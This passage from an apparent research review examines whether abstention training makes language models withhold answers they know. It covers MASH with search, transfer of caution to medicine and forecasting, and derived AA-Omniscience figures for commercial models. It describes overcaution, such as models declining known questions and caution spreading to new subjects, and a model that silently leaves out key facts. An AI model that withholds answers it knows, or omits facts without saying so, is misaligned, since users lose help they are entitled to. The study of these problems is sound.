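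Suppose, in a simplified version, that searching leads to the right answer 60% of the time and halves the reward from 1 to 0.5. A search earns 0.3 on average, so the model should answer from memory only if its chance of being right is above 0.3. If it can't search, the same threshold determines whether it answers or abstains. The researchers don't have to label which questions the model can answer from memory. In the strictest version, a response that searches earns nothing if another response to the same question was right without searching.

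They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B briefly on examples with zero, one or two searches, so that it would try all three options, and then trained it this way. The next table shows results without search. *Known questions* are those the original model always answered correctly. The figures for wrong answers and for known questions declined are calculated from the reported results.

| Training | Natural Questions: right / wrong | Known questions declined | HotpotQA: right / wrong | Known questions declined |
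|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" fine-tuning | 21.7% / 28.4% | 20% | 20.7% / 39.8% | 15% |
| Direct preference optimization | 22.3% / 17.4% | 13% | 19.9% / 17.6% | 12% |
| MASH, strictest version | 20.9% / 15.5% | 19% | 17.3% / 11.6% | 31% |

A model trained only for accuracy, without search, got 26.0% of Natural Questions right. Compared with that model, MASH lost about 0.09 right answers for each error it avoided, while withholding answers at random would lose 0.35. But MASH declined more known questions than a model trained with direct preference optimization did, especially on HotpotQA.

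With a search tool, MASH can look up an answer instead of abstaining. If it searches for something it could have answered from memory, the user usually waits longer but still gets an answer. With search, MASH got 56.4% of Natural Questions right and answered about a third of them from memory.

Gul and colleagues tested models trained on HotpotQA on simpler, single-fact questions from two other sets. Without search, a model trained by an earlier method that penalizes each search declined about 90% of the questions it should have known, while MASH declined 26% to 28%. With search, the earlier model got slightly more questions right than MASH on both sets. Its caution had spread to almost all the new questions, but when it could search, the caution led to extra searches rather than fewer correct answers.

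A model that can search still needs to be able to abstain. Even with search, MASH got about 44% of Natural Questions wrong, because it had to give an answer after searching. The agents in *To Answer or to Abstain* can instead reply "not enough information" after a search.

The method can also train models to ask for help on every question. When Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always gave the right answer, every model learned to do this within 50 training steps. They infer that reinforcement learning that directly rewards abstention would fail too. TruthRL's results show that it doesn't always fail, although other models did stop answering altogether under similar rewards.

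### Medicine, forecasts and harmless requests

Many of the fears about excess caution concern medicine. Pan and colleagues warn that a model could withhold knowledge that would save a life, and Song and colleagues list clinical decisions among the areas that still need testing. Neither team measured such a loss. Kirichenko and colleagues found the opposite problem in MediQ, a set of medical questions, where models almost never abstained when they should have. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, models did give fewer right answers to medical exam questions as the reward for abstaining rose, but those models had trained on medical questions, so their caution had not spread from another subject.

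None of these transfer studies tested probability forecasts. An overly cautious model might give estimates too close to 50% instead of declining to answer, and a count of abstentions would not detect this. If an event has a 90% chance of happening, a forecast of 60% has an expected squared error of 0.18, twice that of a forecast of 90%. Training could also discourage forecasting directly, since some researchers include questions about future events among those a model should decline.

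In the only measurement on harmless requests, Li and Gu gave 64 of them, all with alarming wording, to Qwen3-4B, which refused none before or after training on the payphone problem. With so few requests, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 5%. The effects of stronger interventions can spread further. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, steering along a direction common to three kinds of unanswerable question made models withhold answers in open-ended conversation too. But steering at that strength doesn't show what ordinary training does.

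*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) raises a different worry, that a model rewarded too often for abstaining may never learn to answer from messy evidence. In that case, switching abstention off would not enable the model to give those answers. The paper predicts this problem but does not measure it, and proposes training on documents with irrelevant text mixed in.

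The strongest evidence of transfer is therefore that accuracy training makes models overconfident, which appears across several model families and subjects. Models that learn to abstain when information is missing also do so on new subjects. In Li and Gu's results, this abstention loses about 3 right answers per 100 answerable questions when the training example is well chosen. These experiments neither confirm nor rule out the fear that models will become generally timid, including when giving medical advice or forecasting.

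## What current commercial models show

Most of the experiments so far used small open models, which researchers can retrain and look inside. Outsiders can't do either with the leading commercial models, so the evidence about those comes mainly from test results. Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, the set of hard factual questions, vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

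These hallucination rates are shares of the questions a model didn't get right, so a model with accuracy c and hallucination rate h answers h × (1 − c) of all questions incorrectly. Its coverage is that share plus c, and its risk is that share divided by its coverage. The company doesn't always report all three of its scores together, but any two determine the third. For example, Opus 5.5's Net Score of 48 and hallucination rate of 50% imply an accuracy of (0.48 + 0.50)/1.50, or about 65%.

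The table gives the results per 100 questions. The last three columns are calculated, as are the figures marked with an asterisk.

| Model | Test version | Right | Hallucination rate | Net Score | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 69%* | 46 | 22 | 90% | 24% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1 | 66 or more* | 59% | 46 or more* | 20 or fewer | 86% or more | 23% or less |
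| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | 65* | 50% | 48 | 17 | 83% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 58 | 11% | 54 | 5 | 63% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 48 | 4% | 46 | 2 | 50% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63 | 51% | 43 | 19 | 82% | 23% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 62* | 54% | 42 | 20 | 83% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 50 | 15% | 42 | 8 | 58% | 13% |

The version 1 results come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). They aren't comparable with the version 1.1 results because the questions changed in October. The limits for GPT-6.2 Astra assume that it beat Opus 5.5's best accuracy of 66%, since Artificial Analysis ranks it second only to Claude Fable 5.2. The calculations leave out partially correct answers, so true coverage is slightly higher. Small mismatches between columns come from rounding.

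### Two figures for Gemini 4 Carbon

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon a much lower rate than the 11% in the table. Both figures are for version 1.1 of the test, so a change of test can't explain the difference. Voss doesn't give the effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers. He or she describes 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that get at least 45% of the questions right. That fits Argon, which had a rate of 4% and an accuracy of 48%, so Voss most likely attached Argon's result to Carbon.

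### Less guessing and fewer right answers

Four models in the table have complete results on version 1.1, and among them, models with lower hallucination rates also have lower accuracy. Argon is lowest on both measures, followed by Carbon, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model can't get a question right by declining it. The extra answers that the less cautious model gives are more informative.

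Per 100 questions, Opus 5.5 gave about 7 more right answers than Carbon and 13 more wrong ones. Only about 37% of its extra answers were right. If the two models knew the same facts, Carbon's greater caution mostly prevented errors, and its level of caution suited a scoring rule that takes off one point for each wrong answer. Carbon gave 10 more right answers than Argon and only 2 or 3 more wrong ones, so about 80% of its extra answers were right. If Argon knew as much as Carbon, it was withholding many answers worth giving.

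Which of the four models is best therefore depends on how much an error matters. Fable 5.1 scores highest when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.6, Carbon between 0.6 and about 4, and Argon above that. Someone could reasonably choose Fable 5.1 to suggest quiz answers and Argon to check drug interactions.

On version 1, Argon had a much lower guessing rate than GPT-6 Astra (15% compared with 51%), but it also gave 13 fewer right answers per 100 questions. It gave about 11 fewer wrong answers, so the two models' Net Scores were almost equal.

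GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, show the opposite. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the newer model's rate was 51%, down from 92%, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. These figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol got about 59 of every 100 questions right and 38 wrong. GPT-6 Astra made about 19 fewer errors per 100 questions and gave 4 more right answers, so a model can guess less and be more accurate when it also improves in other ways.

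Voss mentions a study by the company First Page Sage in which AI platforms that declined to answer more often also hallucinated less overall. Declining at random would also reduce hallucinations, so this doesn't show that the platforms declined the right questions.

A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. At one point MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list, at 1%.

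### Successive versions

Comparing versions from the same developer gives somewhat better evidence about training, although developers usually change many things at once. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points below that of Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis published accuracy figures of 56% for the older model and 55% for the newer one.

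These figures are enough to estimate how many right answers were lost for each wrong answer avoided. If the older model's rate was h, it got 44h of every 100 questions wrong, and the newer one got 45(h − 0.38) wrong. The difference is 17.1 − h, which is between 16 and 17 for any possible h. Google's newer version therefore gave about 16 fewer wrong answers and about 1 fewer right answer per 100 questions, a loss of about 0.06 right answers for each wrong answer avoided. Withholding the older model's answers at random would have lost at least 1.3 right answers for each wrong one avoided.

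The next step, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to Argon, lowered accuracy on version 1 by 5 points, although Argon scored 23 points higher on Artificial Analysis's overall index, which also covers coding and other work. Argon could be withholding facts it knows. It could also store fewer facts, because skill at coding or using tools doesn't depend on remembering obscure details. Carbon was then 10 points more accurate than Argon, but its hallucination rate was 11%, up from Argon's 4%. Either Carbon knew more than Argon, or Google had made it more willing to answer, or both.

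According to 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November and said it had the lowest hallucination rate yet in internal tests with Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The report doesn't give the rate, and tests with a coding tool may be weak evidence of factual recall.

OpenAI's results have not moved in one direction. The hallucination rate on version 1.1 was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model doesn't necessarily make more errors, because the rate also rises when a model correctly answers questions its predecessor declined to answer.

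Models can also say less in ways that AA-Omniscience's short factual questions can't detect. Another OpenAI release, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on SWE-Atlas-QnA, one of the tests in a coding index, because it was more likely to leave out key facts, according to Artificial Analysis. It left them out without saying "I don't know", so a count of abstentions would have missed the omissions. The result doesn't show whether the model knew the missing facts.

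The companies' rankings on accuracy and hallucination have also changed. When AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, Anthropic's lead came from low hallucination rates, while OpenAI and xAI did well through higher accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). In Artificial Analysis's April 2026 results, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%. By the end of October, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, and its hallucination rate of about 69% was far above those of Google's models. No company has kept the same level of caution for even a year, which would be odd if how much a model knows determined how cautious it is.

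### What else differs between the models

Comparisons across companies mix the effect of abstention training with the effects of every other difference between the models. Larger models usually recall more facts, and models with newer training text can answer questions about more recent events. Comparisons within one company can have the same problem. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much for GPT-6 Astra as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two may differ greatly in size. If GPT-6 Astra can recall many more facts, it could have withheld many answers that GPT-5.6 Sol gave correctly and still have scored higher. Kalai and colleagues' comparison of o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini has the same problem.

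The effort setting also affects results. The table gives the OpenAI and Anthropic results at maximum effort, but GPT-6 Astra's default is medium, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. The model scored 57 on the overall index at maximum effort and 52 at medium. It took about 200 seconds to start answering at maximum effort and 6 at medium, so many users will never have seen how it behaves at the setting used for the published rate.

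More reasoning effort doesn't always improve a model's score. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon scored 33.4% on a test of reading professional documents at high effort and 28.0% at its highest setting. Opus 5.5 was about as accurate on AA-Omniscience one setting below its maximum as it was at its maximum. Extra reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned, but it might change whether the model answers.

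Changing the questions can change a model's score substantially. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed easy questions, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models then scored lower, as expected on a harder test. But Argon's Net Score rose from 42 to 46 because its wrong answers fell from about 8 to 2 per 100 questions. Several of its earlier "errors" may have been sound answers to faulty questions. A model that answers only when it is sure makes few real mistakes, so mistakes in the answer key account for a larger share of its errors.

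Leaked questions are probably a smaller problem. The published questions could have been in a model's training data, but across 86 models the Net Scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, according to Artificial Analysis. Chance matters more when two models' scores are close. Each model answers the 3,000 questions once, so an accuracy near 60% could easily be off by almost 2 points either way. Chance could account for much of the gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but not for much of the gap between Carbon and Argon.

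### A forced-answer test

None of the published scores shows whether a model could have answered the questions it declined. Testers could find out by making it answer them:

1. Ask every question in the usual way, and record which ones the model declines.
2. In new conversations, ask the declined questions again at the same effort setting, with an instruction to give a best guess.
3. Repeat this at least ten times for each question, and grade every guess.
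4. Give the same instruction with a sample of the questions the model did answer, to check that being told to guess doesn't itself change its accuracy.

Repeating the questions matters most because it can show whether Argon declined questions it could reliably answer. Argon declined about half of the 3,000 questions on version 1.1. If it got 20% of those roughly 1,500 questions right when forced to guess, its accuracy over the whole set would rise from 48% to 58%, the same as Carbon's. It might have had a 0.2 chance of being right on each declined question, in which case abstaining was sensible at any threshold above 0.2. Or it might have reliably known the answers to 300 of them and had no idea about the rest. With ten guesses per question, about 300 questions would have ten right answers in the second case, and practically none would in the first.

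A single average would hide the difference. At a threshold of 0.5, Argon would fail the test on declined questions only if it got more than half of them right. That would put its forced accuracy above 73%, while Fable 5.1, the most accurate model with a published figure in the table, reached 68%. So Argon would probably pass, even if it had withheld hundreds of answers that it knew.

The method works on commercial models. Zong and colleagues forced GPT-5 mini to guess whenever it abstained. Che and colleagues showed with a small open model that repeated guesses can reveal answers a model reliably knows but no longer gives. Running the method on Argon would take about 15,000 short responses, plus the control questions.

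Developers could also compare a new version with the old one question by question. GPT-6 Astra failed to give a full answer, right or wrong, to about 18 of every 100 questions on version 1. The totals don't show how many of those 18 were among the 59 that GPT-5.6 Sol got right, which could be all of them or none. Developers' system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, would be a natural place to publish this comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) already has a section on another honesty problem, "blocker deception". For factual questions, the most useful figure would be the share of questions that the old version got right every time and the new version declines to answer.
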